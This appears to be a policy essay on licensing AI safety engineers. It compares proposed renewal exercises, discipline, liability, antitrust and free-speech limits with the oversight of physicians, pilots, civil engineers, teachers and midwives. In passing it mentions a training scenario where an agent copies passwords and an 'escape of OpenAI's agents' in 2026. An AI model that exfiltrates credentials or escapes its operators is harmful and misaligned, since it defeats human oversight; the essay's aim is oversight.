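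Physicians who score high on this test have better results with patients. ABIM (2025) reported on more than 4,000 hospital physicians and about 260,000 hospital stays. Patients of physicians in the top quarter were 8 percent less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients of those in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 stays. Almanac's later *Low-value Services and Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Performance* (2026) covered 7,089 internists and found that patients of the top quarter were also slightly less likely to receive low-value tests and treatments, 28.6 percent against 31.0.

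Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved* criticizes the mortality study. It mainly objects that the deaths occurred in the two years before the physicians began the test, so the testing can't have prevented any. The physicians had also chosen this form of assessment, and three of the study's authors worked for ABIM. The critic wants a randomized trial that compares the test with ordinary continuing education.

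The complaint about timing defeats any claim that the test makes physicians better, but is a much weaker objection to the claim that the test finds weak ones. In the figures the critic reproduces, physicians in the second and third quarters did nearly as well as those in the top quarter, with 3.8 and 3.9 fewer deaths per 1,000 than the bottom quarter. If the result holds up, the test is good at picking out the people at the bottom, which is all licensing needs, and nearly useless for ranking everyone else.

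Gray, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning*, surveyed endocrinologists taking the quarterly test and received 1,015 replies. Ninety-five percent said they had learned something while answering the questions, and just over half had changed their care of patients or planned to. The lowest scorers were the most likely to study more after seeing their progress reports, at 77 percent compared with 60 percent of the highest scorers. These are the physicians' own accounts, collected mostly by ABIM staff, so they show that physicians found the test worthwhile but not that patients benefited.

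An earlier study of nearly 7,000 new hospital physicians is relevant to whether managers should be allowed to vouch for engineers at renewal. Becker's Hospital Review's *High board exam scores linked to reduced patient deaths* reports that high scores on the first certification exam were associated with fewer patient deaths, but the ratings physicians received at the end of their training were not. Even the rating for medical knowledge, which the exam also measures, had no such association.

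### How airlines check their pilots

Airline pilots must show regularly that they can still fly. Under the federal rule reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 121.441*, an airline may use a captain only if they have passed a proficiency check in the same type of aircraft within the past 12 months. The captain must also have passed a check or completed an approved simulator course within the past six months.

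Much of this takes place in a simulator. The examiner might shut down an engine during takeoff, then have the captain fly an approach on instruments and abandon the landing at the last moment. A pilot who gets something wrong can receive more training and try again, but one who still can't do it may not fly for the airline until they pass. The examiner is often a senior pilot at the same airline whom the FAA has approved for the task. One captain wrote in Flying's *Salt Lake CQ, and Skiing Too* that he trained in the simulator for two days every six months. Captains must also pass a yearly check on the duties of an ordinary flight.

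The pilot training rules give performance more weight than hours. According to CustomsMobile, a pilot may take a proficiency check in place of recurrent flight training. A pilot who is doing well in flight training can also skip the remaining hours by passing the check early. But if pilots fail 20 percent of these early checks at a training base within six months, the airline cannot use this option there until the FAA finds that the training has improved, according to the eCFR.

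Unlike pilots, engineers renewing under the 15-hour rule do not have to show what they have learned. An engineer who learned nothing from a seminar still gets the credit, and so does the provider who taught it badly. Reactor operators are closer to pilots because they take a yearly operating test.

The scenarios required in pilots' checks are standardized, so pilots can often guess what is coming. People who practice only familiar emergencies may do worse in an unfamiliar one, and varied, unpredictable practice seems to prepare them better. But pilots are easier to grade than AI safety engineers because there is an agreed procedure for an engine failure.

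### A two-year cycle and the pace of AI

Many state boards renew engineering licenses every two years. Oklahoma, for example, requires engineers either to complete 30 hours of continuing education per two-year period, with up to 15 extra hours carried over, or to follow the NCEES calendar-year method, according to the State of Oklahoma's *Licensees choosing to use the NCEES Calendar Year Continuing Professional Competency (CPC)*.

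AI can change a great deal within a two-year renewal cycle. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzles and the best AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, a third of a cycle later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted.

The gap between an engineer's courses can be nearly twice as long as the renewal cycle. If a board required 30 hours in 2025–26 and another 30 in 2027–28, an engineer could finish the first set in January 2025 and leave the second until December 2028, almost four years later. The CISSP has a three-year cycle and only suggests a yearly minimum, so a holder could in principle go nearly six years between courses. The NCEES standard requires hours every year and allows no carryover, which limits the gap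 to just under two years.

New license holders could go even longer without continuing education, because the NCEES model rules exempt them from it in their first renewal period. The exemption makes sense for a bridge designer who has just passed an exam, but an AI safety engineer who passed one in early 2026 would already have needed an update by the end of that year.

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, not how dangerous a model is, so it does not show that everything an engineer knows expires in eight months. The statistics behind a good evaluation have not changed. However, an engineer's sense of what a model might be able to do goes out of date, as do the tools for drawing out those abilities and the attacks that get past filters. An engineer with old expectations may see a low score, find it plausible and stop testing.

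Skills can also fade from lack of use. *Medical knowledge decline* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that physician assistants lose medical knowledge after certification because they seldom use it. If that is right, safety engineers need to practice for the decisions they make least often, even when the field has hardly changed.

A two-year license could therefore work if the board scheduled continuing education separately from renewal. Engineers would renew every two years but complete an update session every quarter and a practical test every six months. When a new kind of failure turns up, the board should also be able to require a short briefing before an engineer's next signature, since even quarterly sessions can fall almost six months apart.

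### A renewal scheme for safety engineers

A plausible program for an engineer with the right to sign off on releases would take about 40 hours a year.

| Activity | Hours a year | How the board would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly briefing on new models, attacks and test methods | 12 | A short supervised quiz without AI tools |
| Quarterly incident review | 8 | A written decision, submitted before the engineer learns the outcome |
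| Two practical exercises, six months apart | 16 | An outside examiner grades the work |
| Law and ethics | 4 | Attendance |

Forty hours a year is more than twice the NCEES requirement but equals the amount ISC2 suggests for the CISSP. It is about 2 percent of a working year. It would not include the time an engineer needs to learn a developer's new family of models.

The quiz has to be supervised because an open-book one would test very little. A safety engineer could paste every question into the model they are supposed to judge. ABIM does let physicians consult AI tools during its quarterly test, which is reasonable if they also use them with patients.

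Half of the practical work could be a search for a hidden ability, as in a practical entrance exam but with a newer model. The other half could start with a 2 a.m. alert that an agent has begun copying passwords. The engineer would have to decide whether to shut the agent down, then preserve the logs, work out what it had accessed, and say whether the law required a report within 24 hours. Examiners should change the scenario every time and include some alerts that turn out to be harmless.

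Engineers should not get to choose only the topics they like. Alenezi (2026), in *Educating the Agentic Engineer*, argues that people who supervise AI agents need continuous training in checking the agents' work, because automation leaves them with the hard and unfamiliar failures. He cites a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a reason not to rely on engineers' own sense of how well they work with AI. Their exercise results would be a better guide to what they should study next.

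The incident reviews would borrow from British civil engineering. After the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) urged its members to learn from failures and near misses. From 2026, members must study at least one of three mandatory themes each year and all three within three years. One theme is safety and risk management, and the institution's online library has detailed case studies of major failures (ICE, 2026). IStructE also counts time spent on failure investigations toward continuing education, as well as time spent on reports from CROSS, a scheme that collects safety concerns from engineers.

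It is easy to read about a disaster passively, because the mistake looks obvious in hindsight. In a better review, engineers would see only what the monitoring team saw at the time and write down what they themselves would have done. The escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 would make a good case if the company released enough of the logs. Near misses would be even more useful, because there are more of them and engineers wouldn't already know the outcome from the news.

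The cost per engineer would depend mainly on how many people shared the exercises. Suppose there are 100 license holders and an hour of an engineer's time costs the developer $200. Forty hours would then cost $8,000 per engineer. Building two new exercises a year, with specially trained models, might cost $500,000, or $5,000 per engineer. Examiners might add $3,000 and briefings $1,000, bringing the total to $17,000 per engineer, or $1.7 million for all of them. With 1,000 engineers, the exercises would cost $500 per engineer, and the total per engineer would fall to $12,500. These figures are guesses.

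If five developers split the $1.7 million, each would pay $340,000, which is less than 0.1 percent of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold. They should pay it to the board as a levy, so that no manager can refuse to fund a particular engineer.

An engineer who fails an exercise should be able to take a different one within 30 days. Until they pass, they would keep their license but could not sign for a release. The same rule would work for an engineer who returns after years away. They would not have to make up missed hours, because training on old models would no longer be useful, but they would have to complete the latest briefings and pass a current exercise before signing anything.

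### Who would teach

The people who know most about the newest models work for a few developers, and much of what they know is secret. A university lecturer may learn about a new way of hiding instructions from a model months after the developer's red team did. Courses taught only by outsiders would therefore often be out of date, but having developers teach them would create a conflict of interest, because they would be training the people who are supposed to judge them.

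Existing rules do little to limit training by employers and vendors. NCEES gives credit for in-house courses, IStructE counts seminars by suppliers, and ISC2 accepts vendor presentations. ISC2's chief executive told Infosecurity Magazine that it has also greatly expanded its AI courses and webinars and is adding AI questions to its other certificates. But its courses and exams are unlikely to cover the testing of unreleased frontier models.

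In-house teaching is hard to avoid for a developer's own tools, and it does little harm there. It becomes a problem when an engineer learns only from colleagues. If the whole team believes that a model is safe if it passes a certain test, the next engineer will learn the same belief from an internal course. A board could require at least half of the briefing hours to come from outside the engineer's company.

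Some of those hours could be closed seminars for license holders from all developers. An engineer from one company would describe a test that missed something, how the team found out, and what changed as a result. The company could withhold the exact prompt or the details of a biological experiment, because the others mostly need to know what kind of mistake to look for. NCEES gives double credit for teaching a course the first time, and the same rule would be a good incentive to present at these seminars.

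Developers would resist sharing cases, partly to avoid embarrassment and partly because a description of a failed test can reveal how a model was trained, which would be hard to keep secret after 50 people had heard it. An engineer who spoke without clear permission could also face a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissals. The law could require each developer to contribute a few cases a year and let its security staff review them first, with a fixed deadline to keep the review from being used to block them.

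Public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute could run the seminars and help set the exercises. Their staff test models from more than one developer, so they can notice when two companies make the same mistake. These bodies would need enough experts to do this on top of their own testing, though, and developers can usually pay those experts more.

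## Discipline, malpractice liability and legal limits on licensing boards

An engineer who fails a renewal exercise can train and try again. Discipline is for misconduct, such as signing a safety case without reading the evidence or making up a test result. A licensing board can usually reprimand or fine an engineer, or suspend or revoke their license. A court can separately order the engineer to pay for harm they caused. American antitrust and free speech law restrict what a board may do, and both matter more in AI safety than in bridge engineering.

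### From complaint to appeal

Most cases start when a client, a colleague or a competitor complains. The board's staff first check that the board has authority over the person and the alleged act. An investigator then collects documents, asks the engineer for a reply and may ask another engineer to review the work. If a committee decides to bring charges, the engineer can usually settle by accepting a sanction. If the case doesn't settle, there is a hearing with witnesses, and the loser can appeal to a court.

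A licensing board can act quickly on a complaint. Wayne Nutt, a retired chemical engineer without a license, gave evidence for North Carolina homeowners who blamed a badly designed stormwater system for flooding. An expert for the other side filed a complaint against him on May 12, 2021. According to *Nutt v. Ritter* (U.S. District Court, Eastern District of North Carolina, 2023), the state board charged Nutt a week later. By July 15, after an investigation in which Nutt took no part, the board had found enough evidence that he was practicing engineering illegally, which is a misdemeanor.

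Oregon's board took much longer to decide the case of Mats Järlström, who had studied electrical engineering in Sweden. After his wife got a red-light camera ticket, he worked out that the standard formula for yellow lights ignores drivers who slow down to turn. He emailed the board for help in September 2014 and called himself an engineer. The board opened a case in February 2015, fined him $500 in November 2016 and issued its final order in January 2017 (Beckerman, 2018, *Jarlstrom v. Aldridge*). The case took almost two years, although the main evidence was his own emails and public statements.

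Judging the quality of a license holder's work is harder. The Hyatt Regency case took just under four years from the board's complaint to the end of the appeal. A developer could release several generations of models in that time, so a board for AI safety engineers would need the power to suspend an engineer's right to sign while a serious case was pending, with a prompt hearing to review the suspension.

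Critics often judge boards by the share of complaints that end in discipline, but this can make a board look more lenient than it is, because many complaints may be outside its authority. If a board receives 200 complaints and disciplines 10 engineers, the rate is 5 percent. But if 150 of the complaints were about fees, or about people the board doesn't license, it disciplined 10 of the 50 engineers it could have, or 20 percent. Neither figure includes bad work that nobody reported. At an AI developer, that could be most of the bad work, because the only people who see a careless evaluation are usually colleagues who have signed confidentiality agreements.

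### Why boards discipline too little

Boards often lack the money to investigate, as Sharma concedes about medical boards. The problem would be much worse for a small profession. If 100 licensed safety engineers each paid $500 a year, the board would have $50,000, which would not cover one investigator's salary. A contested case might also require an expert to repeat part of an evaluation on expensive hardware. The board would need public money or a levy on developers.

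Secrecy protects engineers from false accusations, but it also hides lenient decisions. If a board dismisses a complaint or settles it privately, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was right, and the engineer's next employer may not find out about the complaint.

Peers understand the work, but they can imagine making the same mistake and may want to protect the profession's reputation. In frontier AI, an expert reviewer would often be a colleague of the accused engineer or work for a competitor. Academics and government evaluators could do some of the reviewing, though few have run an evaluation at an AI developer.

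Boards can be much tougher on outsiders than on license holders. Neither Nutt nor Järlström held a license, and North Carolina's dental board pursued people who whitened teeth without being dentists. These cases are well known because the outsiders or the government challenged the boards, so they don't show how boards spend most of their time. But boards have a clear incentive to pursue outsiders, because doing so protects the members' business and it is usually easier to prove that someone has no license than that a license holder did poor work.

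### Investigating work that is a trade secret

Suppose an engineer signs a safety case stating that a model gives little help with biological weapons. A former colleague complains to the licensing board that the team tested only a version trained to refuse such requests. To investigate, the board needs the test logs, the engineer's messages and perhaps the model itself, all of which belong to the developer. The developer holds no personal license, so the board can't get it to cooperate by threatening to revoke one.

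The law would therefore have to let the board demand records from the company, and require the company to keep the evaluation file and the tested version of the model for several years. The engineer could also send the board a hash of the file on the day of signing. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file is altered even slightly. The board could store the hash without seeing any secrets, and later use it to check whether the company had handed over the original file.

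Investigators could read the records in a secure room at the developer, or at a public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The board could hold the hearing in private where it dealt with dangerous or commercially valuable details, but should publish a decision that names the rule, the conduct and the sanction. In this example, the board could report that the engineer had concealed which version the team tested, without revealing any of the prompts.

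The accused engineer needs access to the same records. Otherwise, a developer that has dismissed the engineer could supply only the documents that support its own account. The board should be able to draw a conclusion against whichever side withholds evidence, and to drop the case if the developer's refusal to supply records makes a fair defense impossible.

### Customary care

In an ordinary malpractice suit, unlike a disciplinary case, the plaintiff must prove that the professional breached a duty of care and that the breach caused an injury.

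In ordinary negligence law, people must take the care that a reasonable person would take. Following common practice helps a defendant but doesn't prove that the defendant took reasonable care. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

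Professionals traditionally get more protection. Under the customary care standard, a physician who follows the profession's accepted practice is generally not negligent, even if a jury thinks the practice should have been better. Courts defer to the profession partly because jurors can't easily judge technical decisions and because a licensed profession has common training, recognized standards and a body that can punish members who ignore them. American courts have mostly declined to treat software developers as professionals for this purpose, and Choi's objection about missing standards applies to AI engineers too.

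Whether a court applies customary care or ordinary negligence could decide a case. Suppose safety engineers normally spend three weeks testing a model for a dangerous ability, and one engineer does this carefully and finds nothing. Six months later, a user gets the model to help with an attack. The engineer would have a strong defense under customary care, but under ordinary negligence a jury could decide that three weeks was too short and that the whole industry had been careless.

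This protection would let a careful engineer sign without fearing liability for every undiscovered flaw. It would also give developers an incentive to keep customary standards low. A handful of companies with similar launch pressures would set the custom in frontier safety, whereas thousands of hospitals and medical schools influence what counts as good medicine. Even in medicine, courts don't always defer to custom. In 1974 Washington's highest court held ophthalmologists liable for not giving a younger patient a simple glaucoma test, although the profession didn't routinely test people her age.

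A legislature could limit the protection to engineers who followed a standard that the licensing board had published with input from people who don't work for the developers. An engineer who knew of a specific danger that the standard missed should still have to act on it.

### Who pays for the insurance

Sharma expects employers to buy their engineers' malpractice insurance, and they would have to, since few engineers could afford meaningful coverage. If an engineer had a 1 in 200 chance each year of a $2 million claim, the expected cost would be $10,000 a year before the insurer's expenses and profit. Nobody has the claims history to check this guess.

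The terms of an engineer's liability insurance could affect their independence. Many professional liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, regardless of when the mistake happened. If a developer fires an engineer and cancels the coverage, the engineer might be uninsured when sued two years later over an old safety case. The law could require the developer to keep paying for coverage of past work. It could also require the developer to pay for a separate lawyer for the engineer in disciplinary cases, because the developer may want to blame the engineer.

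Insurance for individuals could not pay for a catastrophe. A $5 million policy would cover half a percent of $1 billion in damage, the threshold for a catastrophic risk under California's law. Most of the liability has to stay with the company, which made the money from the release and is usually already liable for its employees' negligence at work.

### When hundreds of people shape one model

In the attack example, one team may have left virology papers in the training data. Another trained the model to follow instructions more persistently, a third set the filter too loosely, and an executive shortened the testing. The safety engineer approved the result. Holding everyone liable for the whole outcome could expose a junior programmer to a claim over decisions by people she had never met. But if each person were liable only for their own part, the victims might be unable to prove that any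 one part had caused the harm.

An engineer is easier to blame, and so takes on more personal risk, when the law forbids releasing a model without the engineer's signature. An evaluator who only advises the company can argue that the company would have released the model anyway, but that argument mostly disappears if approval is required.

One solution is to separate discipline from compensation. The signing engineer would answer to the board for reviewing the evidence properly, and other license holders would answer for the parts they certified. The company would pay for the harm, and engineers would pay personally only if they had lied or knowingly ignored a serious danger. This would weaken the financial incentive to be careful, but losing a license and a career is a large penalty for someone on a salary.

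Without such a rule, a developer might use the engineer's signature to shift responsibility. The board should therefore examine the conditions under which the engineer worked. An engineer who asked for the unrestricted model in writing, was refused and signed anyway would still be at fault, but the record should also lead to a penalty for the company.

### Antitrust law

According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2015), North Carolina's dental board had six dentists, a hygienist and one consumer. The board sent cease-and-desist letters to non-dentists who offered teeth whitening and to manufacturers of whitening products. The Federal Trade Commission found that the board had unreasonably restrained competition.

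The board argued that it was immune because it was a state agency. Federal antitrust law generally does not stop a state from restricting competition as a matter of its own policy. But the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) ruled that a board controlled by active participants in the market it regulates is immune only when the state actively supervises it. North Carolina had not actively supervised the board. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, be able to veto or change them, and not take part in the market itself.

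Sharma gives the example of a profession that bans the open release of highly capable models. If a state board with a majority of engineers from OpenAI and Anthropic imposed such a ban, it would hurt Meta or a startup that competes by releasing its models openly. Even if the ban were excellent safety policy, it would look much like dentists banning cheap teeth whitening. A board that told an independent testing firm to stop selling automated evaluations would face a similar problem.

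A board that loses immunity could still win the case by showing that its rule was a reasonable restriction. Suspending one engineer for faking results would be unlikely to harm competition. The legal risk is greatest for broad rules about who may do the work or which products the profession will approve.

Sharma's cap of half the seats for practicing engineers might not be low enough to avoid antitrust problems. The court referred to a "controlling number" of decision-makers, and half the votes may be enough to control a board if a tie blocks action. A state could give most seats to people with no business interests in AI, or have an official review important rules before they take effect. That official would need enough expertise to disagree with the engineers. A federal board, as Sharma proposes, would probably avoid the problem, because antitrust law generally does not apply to federal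 agencies.

### Free speech and the practice of engineering

The First Amendment limits what the government can do to speech, so it applies to state licensing boards. It does not apply to private employers, so it would not have helped the researchers OpenAI dismissed. It also does not stop a private certifying body from expelling a member for an unpopular opinion.

Most engineering involves some speech, since engineers write reports and give advice. Judges therefore ask whether a licensing rule mainly regulates professional conduct or targets speech itself.

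Oregon's board admitted in court that it had violated Järlström's rights. Magistrate Judge Beckerman thought it mattered most that he had not been providing a professional service. She refused to strike down the whole licensing requirement and distinguished him from two other people the board had pursued, who had prepared technical analysis for clients. By then, the board had written new rules limiting the requirement to work done "in a commercial or professional context".

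She did strike down Oregon's restriction on the title "engineer". *Oregon Engineer Wins Traffic-Light Timing Lawsuit* (Wilson, 2019), an announcement from Järlström's lawyers, reports that she cited the board's "history of overzealous enforcement actions". The engineers' society NSPE reads the decision more narrowly. Its *Federal Court Ruling Preserves Professional Engineer Designation* treats the decision as applying to the generic word, which leaves "professional engineer" reserved for license holders. An AI board would be in a similar legal position if it reserved "licensed AI safety engineer" and left "AI safety engineer" to everyone who already uses it.

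Nutt's case went further because he had written a technical report for one side of a lawsuit. He had worked legally without a license for decades under North Carolina's industrial exemption. The state board dropped its objection to his testimony but argued that investigating the drainage system and writing the report were conduct rather than speech. The judge disagreed because the calculations were the basis for the opinion Nutt wanted to express.

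The judge also found that the board had no evidence that it had seriously tried a less restrictive rule. State law already provided one by barring unlicensed people from stamping reports with an official seal. The board's own expert agreed that the public would likely rely on the seal as a sign of competence. The board let the appeal deadline pass in January 2024, according to the Institute for Justice's *Victory for North Carolina Engineer in First Amendment Case* (2024).

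Four months later the same board won against Michael Jones, a drone operator who wanted to sell aerial maps that customers could use to take measurements. In *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Ritter*, a federal appeals court upheld the requirement for a surveyor's license (Wynn, 2024). The court listed several factors for separating conduct from speech. A rule is more likely to regulate conduct if the work has legal, economic, health or safety consequences, and more likely to target speech if it covers traditionally public places or seems aimed at unpopular views. Jones's maps could mislead a client about a boundary, he would have sold them privately, and they expressed no dissent.

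The appeals court also made such rules easier to defend. If a rule regulates professional conduct and affects speech only incidentally, the state needs a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between the rule and that interest, but it doesn't need specific evidence that it considered alternatives. Other federal appeals courts have been even more lenient toward states. Nutt won largely because his board lacked that evidence, so a similar plaintiff might now find it harder to win in North Carolina. However, criticizing a public drainage system looks much more like dissent than making a map for a builder does.

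### A warning against enforcing opinions

In March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court limited licensing boards' power over people who already have licenses. Colorado had barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, even through conversation alone. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, the Court held that the law, as applied to talk therapy, favored one viewpoint and had to face much stricter review. Only Justice Jackson dissented.

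The majority accepted that licensing laws traditionally set qualifications, but did not think this automatically gave a right to dictate a professional's views. It wrote that a prevailing standard of care "cannot mark the outer boundary" of what professionals may say in future. It distinguished malpractice suits, which leave more room for speech because the plaintiff must prove an injury. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, added that a law restricting speech on a subject without favoring one side would be a harder case.

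The Bloomberg Government opinion article *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the decision threatens any professional discipline that someone can plausibly call a limit on speech. NetChoice, a technology industry group, reads the decision as a warning against state bills that dictate what AI systems may say. Both readings go beyond the law the court reviewed, which openly allowed one side of a debate and banned the other.

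Three weeks later, the court declined to hear Jones's case and a similar one about surveying, according to MGM Law's *Drones, Maps, and the First Amendment* (2026). Declining a case does not endorse the lower court's decision. In its *Petition for Rehearing* (2026), 360 Virtual Drone Services asked the court to reconsider because of the Colorado ruling, and the request was still pending in mid-June.

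### What a board could require of safety researchers

Much AI safety work consists of papers, public warnings and advice, so requiring a license for all of it would probably be unconstitutional. The table shows how the cases might apply.

| What the researcher does | Could a state require a license? | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a paper or blog post about a model's dangers | Almost certainly not | Järlström |
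| Testifies, or writes an expert report for a lawsuit | Probably not | Nutt |
| Advises a paying client privately on whether to release a model | Probably | Jones, and the two Oregon consultants |
| Signs the safety case that the law requires before release | Very likely | Jones |

A developer's risk assessment can fall into two rows, because it may be both the basis for a release and a report that the company publishes. The safest rule would let anyone write, publish or criticize the assessment, but let only a license holder sign it as the basis for a release. This is close to the seal rule that the judge in Nutt's case preferred, and it would protect the public without making outside researchers get permission to disagree.

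The board should discipline license holders for how they do the reserved work. It could punish an engineer who signed a safety case with invented scores or hid a failed test. It could probably also require every signed safety case to list the tests and their limits, whatever the engineer concluded. But a rule against either "alarmist" or reassuring predictions about AI would favor one side of an unsettled dispute. An engineer who approved a model at work after a proper review should still be free to write that the profession's standard tests are nearly worthless.

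## Measured effects of licensing on quality, pay and labor supply

The Supreme Court distrusted North Carolina's dental board largely because dentists stood to earn more if nobody else could whiten teeth. Many economists distrust licensing for the same reason. They have measured its effects on pay and employment more often than its effects on quality. There are no effects to measure yet for AI safety engineers, so the evidence has to come from other occupations.

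### The economic argument

Licensing can help when buyers can't tell good work from bad. Suppose a careful building inspector charges $1,000, a careless one charges $600, and their reports look the same. Most customers will choose the cheaper inspector, and the careful one will have to cut corners or find other work. A license that keeps out careless inspectors prevents this. It can also protect people who didn't hire the inspector, such as the neighbors of a house with dangerous wiring.

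But licensing also reduces the number of people who may do the work, which lets license holders charge more. Some customers will then go without, do the job themselves or hire someone worse. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020), a study of early American midwives, adds that license holders who face less competition may have less reason to do good work. Theory alone can't show whether licensing leaves customers better off.

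Hur, Kleiner and Wang (2018), in *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market*, use a simple model of how licensing affects pay. With n engineers in the market, the price of a unit of work is

p = b + (1 − b)(2c + a) / (an + 2c + a)

Here a is how quickly the price falls as engineers supply more work, and b and c describe how much they dislike doing it. If a is 0.01, b is 0.2 and c is 0.1, the price with 40 engineers is about 0.48 per unit of work. If a harder exam cuts their number to 20, the price rises 28 percent, to 0.61. Each engineer also does about 50 percent more work, so the total amount of work falls by only about a quarter. But if unlicensed people can do the same work, the number of engineers, n, is effectively very large, and the price falls toward b, its level in a competitive market.

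As in Sharma's bridge example, the argument for licensing AI safety engineers rests on preventing harm to the public rather than protecting the developer that hires them.

### American engineers

The chapter by Hur, Kleiner and Wang is the closest existing evidence for AI safety engineers. It uses 2001 to 2012 data from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The economists scored each state on how hard it was to get an engineering license, with points for required education, experience, exams and continuing education. In 2009, Texas and Illinois scored 9 and Virginia scored 1.

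They then made raw and adjusted comparisons of the strictest states with all the others. The adjusted comparison accounts for differences in engineers' age, schooling and experience, lasting differences between states, and nationwide changes in a given year.

| | Share with a license, 2012 | Pay, raw | Pay, adjusted | Hours, raw | Hours, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 31% | +1.3% | −0.8% | +1.0% | +1.0% |
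| Electrical | 9% | +2.3% | +2.6% | +1.5% | +1.2% |
| Industrial | 9% | +4.2% | −1.4% | +0.5% | +0.8% |
| All three | – | +2.4% | +0.7% | +1.0% | +0.9% |

None of the adjusted differences is statistically significant. For all three groups combined, the confidence interval for the difference in pay runs from about −2.4 to +3.8 percent, so stricter rules probably did not raise engineers' average pay by much. The adjusted difference in hours is about 22 minutes in a 40-hour week.

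The economists also tried to isolate the effect of requiring a professional exam, but by their count only Ohio and Arkansas introduced one during the period. In one adjusted estimate, the exam lowered pay by about 10 percent, the opposite of what their model predicts. This is weak evidence, because anything else that affected engineers' pay in those two states could have caused the drop.

Hur and colleagues conclude that the regulation of engineers is "too diffuse" to affect pay or hours. Most engineers work in a field with a licensing law but never get a license, and many don't need one because of the industrial exemption. The survey also didn't record who had a license. If a license raised its holder's pay by 15 percent, average pay for electrical engineers would rise by just 1.35 percent, because only 9 percent of them had one. That increase would be too small for this study to detect.

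Another weakness of the scores is that they measure how hard it is to get a license, but not how much work requires one. A state could score 9 and still exempt nearly every factory.

The results from Hur and colleagues suggest that a license for AI safety engineers would have little effect on the labor market if developers could ignore it. The results can't show what would happen if every major release needed a license holder's signature, because few American engineers in industry work under such a rule. The study also did not measure safety.

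### Pay, employment and moving between states

Estimates for licensed workers in general are much larger. Morris Kleiner and the economist Alan Krueger found that license holders earn 11 to 18 percent more than other workers, according to Anderson and colleagues. But people who get a license may be more capable or ambitious, and might have earned more without one.

*Disparate Impacts of Teacher Certification Exams* (Deneault, Riehl and Zou, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing people who barely passed a Texas teaching exam with people who barely failed, since the two groups should be nearly identical in ability. Failing cost the average candidate about $10,000 in earnings, mainly because it delayed the start of a teaching career. Most of those who failed eventually passed. Over ten years, the loss was $7,800 for white candidates and $12,200 for Black and Hispanic candidates.

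For an AI safety engineer, the delay might matter more than the money, because an engineer who failed and had to wait a year for the next exam could miss the chance to work on a generation of models.

Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimated the gains and losses from licensing by studying occupations that some states license and others don't. Licensing raised pay and hours but reduced employment. Customers paid more but also valued the service more, which offset 80 percent of the price increase. If a license added $10 to a bill, customers thought the service was worth $8 more. Licensing reduced the total value that workers and customers gained from the occupation by about 12 percent. Workers bore 70 percent of the loss, partly because of the cost of training.

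That result is mainly evidence about occupations that only some states license. States generally agree that surgeons need a license, so a comparison between states can't show what would happen without one. Kleiner and Soltas also found better results in occupations that more states license. Deneault and Riehl (2026) object in *Should States Reduce Teacher Licensing Requirements?* that the estimate assumes states' licensing choices are as good as random. The estimate also infers quality from pay and employment rather than measuring it directly.

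Licensing can also make it harder to change jobs. In a 2020 article, Janna Johnson and Kleiner studied moves between states in 22 licensed occupations, adjusting for differences in how often people in each occupation move long distances. In occupations where each state had its own exam, people were 7 percent less likely to move to another state. Johnson and Kleiner found no such effect in occupations with a national exam. Kleiner and Xu (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Labor Market Fluidity*, also found that licensing makes the labor market less fluid.

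These studies support a national exam for AI safety engineers. If California and New York each had their own exam, an engineer in a dispute with a San Francisco developer would find it harder to leave for a developer in New York.

### Quality

The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from the licensing of midwives. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began requiring midwives to be licensed. Most births took place at home with a single doctor or midwife, so it is easier to link a death to the attendant's training than in a modern hospital.

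Anderson and colleagues compared changes in death rates between states that adopted a midwife licensing law and states that did not. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent. In one version of the analysis, the reduction was about 44 deaths per 100,000 births, compared with an average of 648. Midwives attended about 40 percent of births before the First World War. If the whole reduction occurred among their patients, deaths in that group fell by about 18 percent.

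The study is convincing because deaths did not start falling faster before the laws took effect, and licensing had no clear effect on deaths from tetanus or from infections unrelated to childbirth, which should also have fallen if hygiene had been improving everywhere. Licensing did not measurably reduce the number of professional midwives, though the census missed many women who helped at births informally. The requirements were often modest. In eight of the 18 states with usable data, a midwife could qualify by taking basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer.

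The results for teachers are more mixed. Larsen, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution*, recorded 37 kinds of licensing rules from 1991 to 2007. They measured teachers' quality by the average admission test score at the college each had attended. Where states tightened their rules by one standard deviation, quality rose by 0.14 standard deviations among teachers near the bottom but did not change significantly on average or near the top.

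The improvement under teacher licensing came from required academic courses. The economists found no reliable effect from tests or background checks. Larsen cautioned that the study doesn't show how well anyone teaches and may not apply to other occupations, according to SIEPR's *Teacher licensing laws keep out least qualified teachers*.

In 2010 Texas replaced its exam for teachers up to fourth grade with a harder one that also covered fifth and sixth grade material. First-attempt pass rates fell from 94 to 77 percent among white candidates and from 68 to 45 percent among Black and Hispanic candidates. Deneault and colleagues found no measurable improvement in students' test scores. This gives some support to having a separate exam for each AI safety specialty.

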